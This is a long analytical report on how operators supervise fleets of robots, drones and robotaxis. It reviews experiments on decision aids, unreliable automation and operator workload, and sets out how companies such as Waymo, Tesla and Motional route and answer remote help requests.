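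Forty people took part in the whole project, probably about 20 of them in the test of the agent. Each of these completed two 20-minute missions with the agent's advice and two without. With the advice, they found 20 percent more targets and the drones scanned 26 percent more of the area. They also adjusted the search settings 6.75 times per mission instead of 2.25, so some of the gain probably came from prompting people to make useful adjustments they rarely thought of. Workload was about the same. The evidence for the gain in targets is weaker than it looks, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the direction the researchers hoped for. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The gain in area would still be significant under a two-sided test.

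These agents succeeded where the forced queues did not, and the studies don't fully separate the possible reasons. The operator could see all the robots and refuse the advice. The recommendations covered the main task as well as breakdowns, and the score behind them estimated the mission's real goal instead of the number of repairs. Letting operators refuse advice is not enough on its own, since the highlighted recommendations in Crandall and colleagues' maze brought no measurable gain. It may not be necessary either, since Swamy and colleagues' automatic switching did help.

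Where the advice appears also matters. Barr and colleagues first put the drones' alerts and the agent's recommendations in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to answer the alerts and often missed the recommendations, so the researchers merged the two into one list with different colours. Operators still handled many alerts that the agent had not recommended, partly because the agent took a few seconds to update its list.

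### Approval, veto and automation that changes during the work

Ruff and colleagues (2002) had operators hunt for targets with simulated aircraft, either under manual control or with software whose actions the operator could approve or veto. They also varied the accuracy of the software's advice. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, report that approval did better than veto and had a clear advantage over manual control. Wong and Seet (2017), in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, summarize work by Ruff and colleagues in which workload rose as operators took on more aircraft, up to four.

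Reviewing earlier experiments, Porat and colleagues write that operators controlled four or five vehicles when they had to approve the software's decisions, and eight to twelve only when the software acted unless they vetoed it. These counts come from separate experiments with different missions, so the difference can't be attributed to the veto arrangement alone.

Veto should still raise the count, judging by a simple calculation. Suppose each vehicle proposes an action every two minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to check and approve it. At the 70 percent limit on busy time that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one person can handle about four vehicles. Under veto, the operator might glance at each proposal for only 10 seconds and could then handle about eight. The increase comes entirely from checking less, which is safe only if the proposals rarely need correcting.

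Adaptive automation changes how much help the operator gets as the work goes on. The software might take over route planning when the operator is overloaded and hand it back later. In the studies that Porat and colleagues review, Wilson and Russell found more potential in fitting the help to each individual than to a group average. Calhoun and colleagues let pilots switch between four modes, ranging from manual control to ordering a whole manoeuvre with one command. The pilots found this promising and wanted more freedom, including mixing modes within a task.

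Changing the automation can create problems of its own. In an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, people did better when two linked jobs, assigning sensors to aircraft and planning the routes, had the same level of automation than when the levels differed, probably because it was easier to remember what the software was doing. Cummings and colleagues found that when software proposed new plans too rapidly, workload could rise and overall performance fall. An aid that frequently interrupts operators adds to the tasks they must handle. These studies concern how well people work with adaptive or changeable software, and they don't establish how many more vehicles it would let one person run.

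### Experienced operators

Porat and colleagues tested military drone operators with several years of experience. In their first study, five operators monitored the engines, communications and other systems of several simulated aircraft. With a paper checklist, they took five minutes to fully check one aircraft and could manage at most five aircraft. The researchers then added software that marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, and displayed all the aircraft at once. With the software, the check took two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds.

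Later versions added more aircraft and showed each one as a single status icon on the map, with an alert if it left its route. The operators then noticed a wrong route in 5 seconds on average instead of 3 minutes, and managed 15 to 17 aircraft. This is the clearest case in these experiments of an aid raising the number of aircraft one person can supervise, but the same five people tried each version in turn, at least a month apart, and may have improved with practice.

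The researchers then added graphs of each reading over time. With the graphs, operators could find the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95 percent of cases, compared with 13 minutes on average before. But the number of aircraft each operator could supervise fell to about ten, because tracing causes took more attention than only noticing that something was wrong. Whether the graphs are worth using depends on whether a company cares more about the number of vehicles per operator or the time to diagnose a fault.

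Watching cameras proved far harder than monitoring engines. Ten operators each had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three aircraft at once. Seven gave up before the scenarios ended. In a separate study, which involved watching vehicles enter and leave a building, researchers gave a single operator software that could repeat a camera movement the operator had sketched, cycle the camera through a list of points, or make one aircraft follow another. With two aircraft, these tools cut the time the operator needed to settle into the mission from six minutes to two. They made little difference to missed vehicles. The share of exits missed rose from 2 to 3 percent, and the share of entrances missed fell from 4 to 3 percent.

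A single operator with the tools could also handle three aircraft, but missed 3 percent of exits and 3 percent of entrances, against 1 percent of each for a team of three people without the tools. The team more often reported the same vehicle twice (25 percent against 8) and took longer to settle. With four aircraft, single operators felt lost and sometimes stopped looking at one of the video feeds, even with the tools. Porat and colleagues conclude that the aids improved a single operator's performance without raising the limit much beyond three.

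### How far the counts agree

Reviews of human control ratios, the number of vehicles per person, give figures that look contradictory. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite an estimate by Wang and colleagues that one person can control from four to more than nine robots, depending on the robots' autonomy and the demands of the surroundings. The limits of six and nine in Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski's review fall within that range. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, surveys work in which the ratio ranges from two or three people for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16.

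The figures vary mostly because studies mean different things by running a robot. In the same laboratory, Porat and colleagues' operators could supervise 15 aircraft when the task was health monitoring and about three when they also had to control cameras. Wong and Seet describe one experiment in which workload rose significantly at four robots when the robots moved materials, and another in which it rose significantly at eight when they inspected areas. Any single figure therefore depends on the job as much as on the person, and an aid that raises the number for one job may not raise it for another.

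The most useful evidence on team size comes from the few studies that varied both the number of robots and the help operators received. Rosenfeld and colleagues summarize two, and neither aid made a larger team worthwhile. In the study by Chien and colleagues, people with an event log did no better with six robots than with three, and some did worse. Chen and colleagues built RoboLeader, a program that turns the operator's intentions into orders for the robots. It generally shortened the mission, but overall performance was still worse with eight robots than with four.

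Even without an aid, the number of robots a person runs can change without an equal change in results. Whetten and colleagues had 48 novices search simulated buildings for bombs, alone or in pairs. In the version with only bombs, a person working alone kept 3.5 robots active on average, and a person in a pair kept 2.2 active. Bombs found per person fell from 5 to 3.6, but the researchers conclude that performance did not decline because the drop was not significant. With only eight people working alone and eight pairs, the test could easily have missed a real difference. In a version that also had mines, the number of mines found per person fell from 28 to about 15, which the researchers attributed to the easy mines running out. People in pairs had more attention to spare and answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander. The result supports measuring fan-out and performance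 separately, but it is weak evidence that people can run fewer robots without performing worse.

The table sets out which of the three outcomes each test of an aid measured.

| Test | People | Robots | More robots per person | Better results | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, first experiment | 30 | 6 | Not tested | Faster reactions, no more victims found | Not tested |
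| Lewis and colleagues, second experiment | 30 | 8 | Not tested | No more victims found | Most victims missed with the open list |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, advice against none | 30 | 10 | Not tested | 24 orders against 22 | Not compared |
| Barr and colleagues | About 20 | 6 | Operators' own guess only | 20 percent more targets | Not compared |
| Porat and colleagues, health monitoring | 5 | 5 to 20 | From 5 to about 15 | Faults noticed in seconds | Not compared |
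| Porat and colleagues, camera tools | 6 | 2 | Not tested with these two aircraft | Settled in 2 minutes instead of 6 | About the same share of vehicles missed |

Operators in Barr and colleagues' study guessed that they could manage 7.5 drones with the agent and 6.8 without it. No one flew more than six, and people who enjoy an aid may well overrate it.

Two studies from 2026 look more closely at when people step in, but each uses a single robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, each participant watches the same recorded run of a simulated tunnel robot until they intervene. The researchers can therefore compare how soon novices and experts act, and ask whether novices prefer a robot that requests help. In the physical trial in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, the participant supervises Spot, a four-legged walking robot, outdoors while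 checking the objects it reports. Both designs are suited to studying when a robot should interrupt a busy person, but with one robot there is no queue, so they can't measure how many robots a person could run.

### Students in short sessions and operators on long shifts

Participants in these experiments were mostly students or novices, and sessions lasted between a few minutes and 40 minutes. These conditions probably don't distort some comparisons much. Reorienting to a new robot takes time for anyone, and there is no obvious reason a forced queue would slow novices but not experts. The limits that Porat and colleagues found with experienced operators also resemble those in studies of novices.

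The size of an aid's effect may change with practice. Rosenfeld and colleagues noticed in early tests that computer science students did much better on their second attempt at the warehouse job, so they counted only the second session in their first two comparisons. Lewis and colleagues gave people 15 or 20 minutes of training and counted all the results. An aid may help most while people are still learning and matter less after a month, or it may begin to help only once they know when to ignore it. Skill also varied widely among the students of other subjects. The standard deviation of their scores, a measure of spread, was 3.7 to 5.5 orders, compared with at most 1.3 among the computer science students.

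The operators in Lewis and colleagues' second experiment also worked at an unusually steady pace, repairing about one robot a minute without a quiet stretch. On a long shift with a mature fleet, an operator may wait a long time for a request and then get several together. In the study by Porat and colleagues, operators who checked five aircraft by hand called the work exhausting within an hour, while pairs who shared two aircraft said it was calm to the point of boredom. Fifteen minutes of constant breakdowns can't show whether an operator would stay alert in the sixth hour of a quiet shift. The simulator in Lewis and colleagues' experiments also reported breakdowns correctly, so operators never learned to distrust the panel.

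Researchers can learn almost nothing about rare, serious errors from experiments this short. Thirty people working for 15 minutes each provide 7.5 hours of data per condition. If unaided operators make one serious error in 100 hours, researchers would see none about 93 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an aid that halves the rate, they would need nearly 5,000 hours in each condition, which no laboratory will pay students to work. A company with 20 operators on duty around the clock accumulates 5,000 hours in about ten days, so it could run the comparison if it also counted the errors that raise no alarm.

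## Controlled experiments on operators who receive wrong advice

Laboratory sessions are too short to catch rare errors, so researchers can build errors into the aid on purpose. They then record whether the operator corrects the bad advice, follows it, or fails to notice that advice is missing.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as approving a crossing the software proposed even though a tram is in plain view. An error of omission is failing to act because no alert came, as with the robot driving along the road under a green tile. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice at the automation's first failure, after people had repeatedly seen it work correctly. Operators are especially vulnerable then because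 they have had no reason to doubt the aid.

Rubber-stamping, or routinely approving recommendations without examining them, makes errors of commission likely, but it is hard to detect from acceptance rates. Suppose two operators each receive 100 proposals, of which 2 are wrong, and each accepts 98. One rejects the two wrong proposals, while the other rejects two good ones and approves both wrong ones. Their acceptance rates are the same, so the 98 percent that some of the warehouse students reached is not by itself evidence of carelessness. Only their responses to wrong advice would show whether they were careless.

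### Too many alerts and missing alerts

*Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Chen and Barnes, 2012) summarizes work by Meyer, who distinguished compliance, which is responding when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is continuing with other work when no alert sounds. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, and frequent misses reduce reliance.

Suppose an operator who trusts the alerts opens each one within 5 seconds, while an operator who has seen mostly false alarms finishes the current job first and takes 40. The second operator also reaches the real alerts 35 seconds later, because they look like the false ones. Hospital staff call this problem alert fatigue. An operator who has learned that the system misses problems may respond promptly to alerts but keep opening the cameras of robots that raised none, which protects those robots but takes time from other work. An operator who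 hasn't noticed the misses keeps trusting the quiet periods and loses the robots that have problems without raising an alert.

In experiments by Dixon and Wickens, people got worse at the job the aid was meant to help with when it raised many false alarms. When it missed many problems, performance on their other jobs dropped more, because they spent more time watching for what the aid had missed. A later experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms hurt performance on the aided job more than misses did, and hurt performance on the other jobs at least as much.

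Wickens and Dixon also pooled earlier studies and estimated that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable was worse than no aid. Whether a design meets that threshold depends on how reliability is measured. The detector in the first section's example got about 98 percent of its checks right, but far fewer than 70 percent of its flags were real. Operators see those flags, but not the thousands of checks that correctly raised none.

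### RoboLeader with deliberate errors

Chen and Barnes tested both kinds of error with RoboLeader, the program used in the comparison of four and eight robots. In their first experiment, even perfect advice had not helped people find more targets. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) first reported the second experiment, in which 40 people each supervised four simulated ground robots. They looked for ten armed insurgents in the robots' video while monitoring four gauges and answering a recorded question every 30 seconds. About 600 civilians walked around the area. Each person completed two half-hour missions, one of which added 600 friendly soldiers who also carried weapons.

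Robots sometimes needed a new route, either to avoid a hostile area or to visit an important one. RoboLeader drew a route on the map, and the operator could accept it with a click or change it by dragging its points. A red or blue square on the map marked every real event, so a proposal with no matching square was a false alarm. Operators could therefore check the advice without leaving the screen.

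Each person used one of four versions of RoboLeader. Two were prone to false alarms. Missions with these versions had five real events, and RoboLeader proposed a route for all five, plus four unnecessary routes in the "60 percent" version and one in the "90 percent" version. The other two were prone to misses. Missions with these versions had ten real events, and RoboLeader dealt with eight in the better version and two in the worse.

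The less reliable version of RoboLeader handled two events out of ten. Its 60 percent reliability label fits if ten quiet moments, when it rightly proposed nothing, also count as correct. That makes 12 right out of 20, and 18 out of 20 for the better version. With 70 quiet moments, the same aid would be 90 percent reliable while still missing eight problems in ten. A company that buys an aid on such a figure should ask how the supplier counted the quiet periods.

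People with the miss-prone versions found significantly fewer insurgents and changed a smaller share of the routes that needed changing. But they correctly answered more questions about the state of the mission, such as which areas the robots had searched. Chen and Barnes infer that these people scanned the map more often, at the expense of the video, although they did not track eye movements. Having to watch constantly for unannounced problems seems more likely to have drained their attention than the effort of redrawing routes. People in the worse miss-prone group had to handle eight events alone and those in the better group only two, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of targets they found.

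Only ten people used each version, but the gap in targets found is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The error types are still hard to compare because the miss-prone missions had twice as many real events and may have been busier, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the misses.

The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect and described the aid as "fairly but not always reliable" or "not always reliable". Groups with the miss-prone aid still found fewer targets, so this kind of warning was not enough to protect their other work. Trust ratings for RoboLeader did not differ significantly between the false-alarm and miss groups, although performance did. Asking operators whether they trust an aid may therefore reveal little about which errors are hurting their performance.

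### Queues that leave robots out

In the earlier comparison of open lists and forced queues, the software reported every breakdown. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared the open list with the shortest-job-first queue, which shows a single alarm, at two levels of software reliability. The unreliable software missed some breakdowns, according to the fuller account in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018).

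The researchers expected reliable software to produce better results with either panel. With the single-alarm queue, however, operators found targets and repaired robots about equally well at both levels of reliability. One possible reason is that the open list marks every robot as normal or abnormal, so a robot whose breakdown the software missed appears as normal and falsely reassures the operator. The single-alarm queue doesn't show the status of the other robots, so an operator has less reason to assume that they are fine. If this explanation is right, marking a robot as normal is itself a risk, and a panel might work better if it showed how long ago somebody last looked at each robot.

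Scores alone can't show what operators were paying attention to, because operators can take the same action for different reasons. They may end a robot's task because the robot has finished it or because it can't do it. Chien, Lin and colleagues therefore used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of a few states that can't be observed directly, such as searching for targets or dealing with a failure. Each state makes some actions more likely than others, and the person moves between states with certain probabilities. From the recorded sequence of actions, a computer estimates both sets of probabilities and then the most plausible sequence of states. For example, selecting a robot that raised no alarm looks like a routine check if the operator has just selected three others that raised none.

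The estimated patterns differed fundamentally between the two panels and between the two levels of reliability. Operators with an unreliable queue may therefore have reached a similar score by dividing their attention differently. If so, the stable result calls for caution, because people who compensate for a poor aid over a short session might not keep it up for a whole shift. However, the states are statistical groupings that researchers have to interpret, so the model offers a plausible account of attention rather than a direct measurement of it.

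### Better aids and fewer catches

When an aid makes fewer errors, operators get less practice at catching them and have less reason to look for them, so each remaining error is more likely to get through. Whether the improvement is worth having depends on whether the aid's error rate falls faster than the share of errors that operators miss rises.

Suppose aid A is wrong in 10 of 100 proposals and operators catch 70 percent of the errors, so 3 get through. Aid B is wrong in only 2, and operators catch 20 percent, so 1.6 get through. B is safer than A even though its operators are much less alert. Aid C is wrong in 5, and operators catch 30 percent, so 3.5 get through. C does more harm than A despite making half as many errors, so managers who ranked the aids by accuracy alone would wrongly put A last.

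The decline in checking can be sensible. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and always finds the error, and an uncaught error delays a robot by 5 minutes. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a check saves 30 seconds on average, three times as long as it takes. If one in a hundred is wrong, it saves only 3 seconds, so an operator who wants to reduce delays should stop checking. But when an error could leave a robot in front of a tram, a 10-second check is worthwhile even if errors are very rare. Operators make a mistake when they get used to skipping checks on proposals about parked vans and then skip them at tram lines too.

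The broadest evidence for this trade-off comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranked the systems within each experiment by their degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of the job at a given stage, or if it went beyond presenting information to choosing or carrying out actions. The analysis then correlated that ranking with people's performance, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (matching rankings). More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51 on average over 16 experiments), but with worse performance after it failed and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34 over nine experiments). People's awareness of the situation also fell slightly as automation increased.

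The pattern was sharper in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information for people with systems that choose an action for them. One, by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, studied decisions made with an automated aid. In a robot fleet, the difference is between software that summarizes a problem and software that proposes an answer. The correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure. It also measures how consistent the ranking was, not how much worse people did.

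Most participants were students, but the three experiments that used experts showed the same trade-off, which is mildly reassuring about the gap between novices and working operators. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning consider the analysis's selection criteria reasonable but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable. The failures in this part of the meta-analysis were also complete breakdowns, which an operator can hardly overlook, whereas a triage aid for a fleet more often keeps giving advice that is occasionally wrong. The experiments measure how well people take over, but not whether they notice that they should, which also matters for fleets.

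In the RoboLeader experiment, people may have noticed a smaller share of unannounced events when the aid missed fewer. With the worse miss-prone version, which proposed routes for two events out of ten, people changed about two thirds of the routes. Even if they accepted both proposals, they must have found nearly 60 percent of the eight unannounced events on their own. With the better version, which proposed eight routes, they changed 76 percent, less than the 80 percent they would have reached by accepting every proposal and noticing neither unannounced event. So either they left a good share of the proposals unused or they caught few of the unannounced events. The second seems more likely, since accepting a proposal took one click. People still changed more routes in total with the better version. This evidence is suggestive at most, because each person met only two misses per mission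 with that version and the paper doesn't report them separately.

The trade-off gets worse if a company responds to a better aid by giving each operator more robots. An operator who goes from 100 proposals to 200 with aid B lets through 3.2 errors, slightly more than with aid A. Each robot is safer, but the operator is responsible for more of them.

### Showing reasons or confidence

The most direct remedy is to make advice easy to check. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence, the robot controls and the operator's other task were on separate monitors, and people who were good at dividing their attention became noticeably less willing to act on an aid prone to false alarms. In the RoboLeader experiment, where everything was on one screen and a coloured square confirmed each real event, people with this ability did not become less willing. Chen and Barnes think the ease of checking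 is the likely reason. That explanation is reasonable, but neither experiment tested it, and the two differed in other ways too.

Language models usually give a sentence or two of text rather than a coloured square, so the operator has to find the matching evidence in the camera picture unless the software shows the key image beside each claim. A well-written reason may even make the operator less likely to check it.

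Chien, Lin and colleagues describe work by Cummings and colleagues in which a timeline warned operators of bottlenecks in their schedule. When the timeline did not suggest solutions, operators did no better with it than without it. The researchers noted that vivid displays of coming problems can distract people from their main job. Operators can also become absorbed in a list of recent changes and lose track of the robots.

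Confidence scores direct attention to some proposals at the expense of others. Suppose 5 of 100 proposals are wrong, and an operator who checks all of them casually catches 2. The software then marks 20 proposals as uncertain, and the operator catches 80 percent of the errors among those and 10 percent of the rest. If 3 of the 5 errors are in the marked proposals, the operator catches 2.6 on average. If only 1 is, the average falls to 1.2, which is worse than with no marks. Confidence scores are therefore useful only if the software tends to assign low confidence to its wrong proposals, and several of the detectors described earlier were weakest on errors made with high confidence. The general warnings that RoboLeader's users received could not direct attention in this way, because they applied equally to every proposal.

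### Asking for the operator's judgement first

An operator who has to choose an action before seeing the software's proposal cannot simply approve it. The meta-analysis gives some indirect support for asking operators to choose first. It found that people coped better with a breakdown when the automation had left the choice of action to them, and explains this by saying that choosing actively keeps a person aware of the situation. The support is indirect because the meta-analysis compared systems that made the choice with systems that did not. Operators may also learn to enter a quick guess and then switch to whatever the software proposes.

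In the first section's example, an aid that cut interaction time from 30 seconds to 20 gave a fan-out of 11 robots. If asking first brings interaction time back to 30 seconds, the fan-out falls to 8.5, even if waiting stays at 10 seconds. Asking first on only one request in five raises the average interaction to 22 seconds and leaves a fan-out of about 10.4. That seems a small loss, particularly if the software asks first about actions that a robot can't undo.

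### Inserting known test cases

A fleet manager usually can't tell how many wrong proposals an operator catches, since nobody knows which approvals were wrong. The manager can measure this by inserting deliberately wrong proposals, as long as the software blocks any that the operator approves. These also give operators practice. According to the 2014 meta-analysis, other research had found that experiencing an aid's failures in training changes how people work with it, but none of the 18 experiments it covered had used such training. Familiarity with errors evidently doesn't protect operators completely, since RoboLeader's users practised with the same error type and reliability that they later met and still did worse when the aid was prone to misses.

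Suppose an operator handles 120 proposals an hour, of which 1 percent are wrong, and the software adds three deliberately wrong ones an hour as tests. At 20 seconds each, the tests take one minute an hour. They raise the number of wrong proposals the operator sees from about 1.2 to 4.2 an hour, which should make looking for errors feel more worthwhile. An eight-hour shift supplies 24 tests. If the operator catches half of them, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent, but ten shifts narrow the uncertainty to about 6 points either way.

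The estimate is useful only if the tests resemble real errors. Engineers who invent wrong proposals may make them too obvious, just as researchers produce failures with oddly sized blocks, and an operator who learns to spot the tests will score well without catching more real errors. Past mistakes from the fleet's records make better tests. This method also doesn't cover missing alerts. To test those, the software would have to hide a real request for a while, which a company could do safely only with a simulated robot or one that a second person is watching.

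### Limiting approvals per hour

Chen and Barnes found that operators' workload was higher when RoboLeader was less reliable, and Cummings and colleagues had found that proposals arriving too quickly could lower performance. Both results suggest that operators should not have to judge an unlimited number of proposals. Capping the number they may answer per hour doesn't ensure that they spend the extra time on checking, though, and it makes other robots wait. If 90 requests arrive in an hour and an operator may answer only 60, 30 are left at the end of the hour, and the last of them waits another half hour. Unless the queue is sorted well, one of the 30 may be urgent. A cap therefore works as a safety measure only if the company also adds operators or removes robots, and during a power cut managers would be tempted to suspend it before any other rule.

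### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

RoboLeader's users could accept a route with one click, but changing it meant dragging points across a map. Suppose accepting takes 2 seconds, changing takes 20, a wrong route wastes 5 minutes, and the operator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the route is wrong. The expected loss from accepting is 15 seconds, less than the 18 extra seconds a change would take, so the operator accepts despite the doubt. If a single button rejected the route and produced another within 5 seconds, rejecting would be the better choice.

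Easy rejection can also lead operators to discard good routes. When a route has a 5 percent chance of error, 19 of every 20 rejections discard a good one, and the replacement may be worse. If the new proposals are reliable, the delays are small, about 95 seconds to avoid one 5-minute loss. Incentives can also undo the benefit of easy rejection. The warehouse students who earned money for following a crude agent's recommendations packed few orders, and an operator whose manager counts answers per hour has a similar reason to press the quicker button.

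### Choosing and training operators

Some people handle unreliable aids better than others. With the less reliable miss-prone version of RoboLeader, people with high scores on spatial ability tests changed 74 percent of the routes, and those with low scores changed 56 percent. People who rated themselves good at focusing and shifting attention changed 73 percent, against 60 percent for the rest, but with the more reliable version both groups changed 76 percent. Chen and Barnes support selecting operators with higher spatial ability and suggest training the others to manage their attention.

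These figures come from ten people split into two groups, so they could easily change in a larger study. They also suggest a problem for companies that test an aid on their best operators. The difference in attention was apparent only with the poor aid, so a trial in which the software works well could fail to show who will struggle when it doesn't.

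## How companies route, answer and automate help requests today

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All had replied by 26 March. Their letters are the fullest public account of how working fleets handle help requests, and Markey's office based its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* on them.

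The companies all describe remote assistance, in which a distant person gives a vehicle information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares its operators to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says a truck follows an operator's advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. Remote driving, where a distant person steers and brakes, is rarer. Only Tesla reports authorizing it in service, as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but has used it only in training.

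### Matching a request to an operator

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and software matches the request with a free operator certified for that type. The operator answers, usually within seconds, and returns to a pool that serves the whole fleet, rather than watching particular cars. The easiest requests are checks on whether a car is occupied or clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. Operators' accounts give them access only to the tools that match their certificates. Collisions, dealings with the police and towing go to the Event Response Team, Waymo's most senior operators, who all work in the United States.

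Tesla's operators monitor a queue of help requests, but they can't choose which car to connect to. Internal software assigns each case. This is much like the forced queues in Lewis and colleagues' experiments, although the participants there were also searching for victims.

Certification by type can lengthen waits, because it can divide one pool of operators into several smaller ones. Suppose ten operators hold every certificate, an average request takes a minute, and the work keeps them busy 70 percent of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 4 seconds. If the operators are split into two groups of five, each certified for a different half of the requests, the average wait rises to about 15 seconds, although the total work is the same. Training operators for several types reduces this delay. A small senior team,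 which gets the most serious requests, can't avoid it so easily.

A certificate also helps only if the software labels the request correctly. If a car reports an obstacle but has actually stopped at a fire hose, an operator certified for obstacles has to notice the error and escalate. Markey asked the companies for their escalation procedures. Aurora confirmed that it has some, but none of the seven companies sent a copy.

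None of the letters explains which request goes first when every suitable operator is busy. Waymo reports that alerts to confirm a collision are designed to reach operators in about 100 milliseconds, but this delivery time doesn't show where the alerts rank in the queue. The companies may well use urgency scores, but nothing they have published shows whether they do.

Zoox says it monitors how busy its operators are in real time and, if they are overloaded, can transfer sessions to another centre, bring in more operators or make fewer robotaxis available. Taking robotaxis off the road doesn't lengthen the queue, whereas a cap on approvals per hour does. It probably works better on a busy evening than in a sudden power cut, when the cars already on the road all need answers at the same time.

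### Questions, plans and approvals

Waymo's cars and operators communicate mainly through questions and answers, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). At a construction site with oddly placed cones, for example, a car might send a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The operator sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video. Operators can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it to consider.

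When Motional's vehicle needs help, it stops and sends the operator a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pickup area. May Mobility's operators also approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest their own when a choice may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

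An operator has to look at the cones to say which lane they close, but can approve a plan without examining the scene. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that operators may miss more errors when approving plans than when answering questions, although none of them tested these products.

Rubber-stamping could also affect later versions of the software. Motional writes that path plans reviewed by a person can become "high-confidence training data", meant to reduce the need for help. Suppose 2 of every 100 plans are wrong and operators catch one of them. The other enters the training data as an approved plan, and the vehicle may learn to carry out similar plans without asking. Motional doesn't say whether anyone checks the approvals again before using them.

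The table shows what each company's operators can send to a vehicle and the network delay, the time a signal takes to travel one way. Some of the delay figures come from later correspondence between the companies and Markey's staff.

| Company | What the operator can send | Network delay, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approval of the vehicle's choice, or a suggestion | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
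| Motional | Approval of the vehicle's plan, or another path | 300 milliseconds to the operator, 80 back |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Advice, a new destination or path, a short nudge, a system reboot or, as a last resort, direct control | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | An answer, a lane or a path | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, or a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

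At all seven companies, the vehicle can refuse an operator's advice if it judges the advice unsafe. Waymo's letter cites a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. This check protects against hazards that the vehicle can detect for itself, but it is much weaker against wrong answers to the question the vehicle asked. A car that can't tell whether a lane is closed has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also doubts the safeguard, citing a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an operator.

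### Requests that the vehicle settles itself

Waymo reports that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an operator answers. This is the clearest example of first-line resolution in the letters, although the car's own driving software resolves the request, not a separate triage program. The car keeps analysing the scene while it waits, and it may work out how to proceed, or the scene may change, as when a parked van drives off.

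The share of requests that cars resolve themselves is a poor measure of operators' workload unless the number of requests is also known. Waymo's cars may send a request even when they could confidently proceed. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests an hour and the cars resolve 90 of them, leaving 10 for the operators. If engineers make the cars ask more readily, so that they send 300 and resolve 290, the share rises from 90 to 97 percent, but the operators still answer 10. Slow operators also raise the share, because the cars have longer to find their own way out. A high share can therefore come from excellent software or from a long queue of requests.

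The figure also includes any requests that a car withdrew because it wrongly classified its problem as solved. A withdrawn request still uses an operator's time if someone has already opened it and started to study the scene. Waymo hasn't published how often either happens.

Only Motional gives figures on how requests have changed over time. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles. That share has now fallen to about 6 percent, a drop the company attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance.

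These percentages describe the mix of requests, so they fit very different changes in workload. Suppose that in 2022 there were 90 obstacle requests and 10 others for every 1,000 miles. If the others stayed at 10, obstacle requests fell to fewer than one, and total requests dropped by almost 90 percent. If the total stayed at 100, obstacle requests fell to 6 and the others rose to 94. Motional's explanation fits a large drop better, though it gives no totals. The remaining requests are likely to be harder on average. A vehicle that no longer needs help with parked vans has a longer neglect time, but each remaining request may require a longer interaction time.

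### Seventy operators for 3,000 cars

Waymo has about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per operator, which isn't directly comparable to the 15 to 17 simulated aircraft that experienced operators could monitor in Porat and colleagues' study, because each of those operators was responsible for a fixed set of aircraft. Waymo's operators share requests from the whole fleet and look at a car only after it requests help.

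The figure of 43 cars per operator probably also overstates how many are on the road at once. The fleet drives just over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If cars in service average 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 are moving at any time, or 23 per operator. Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential even though it has published the number of cars and the number of operators, so its internal ratios are presumably based on something more specific, such as operators certified for each type of request.

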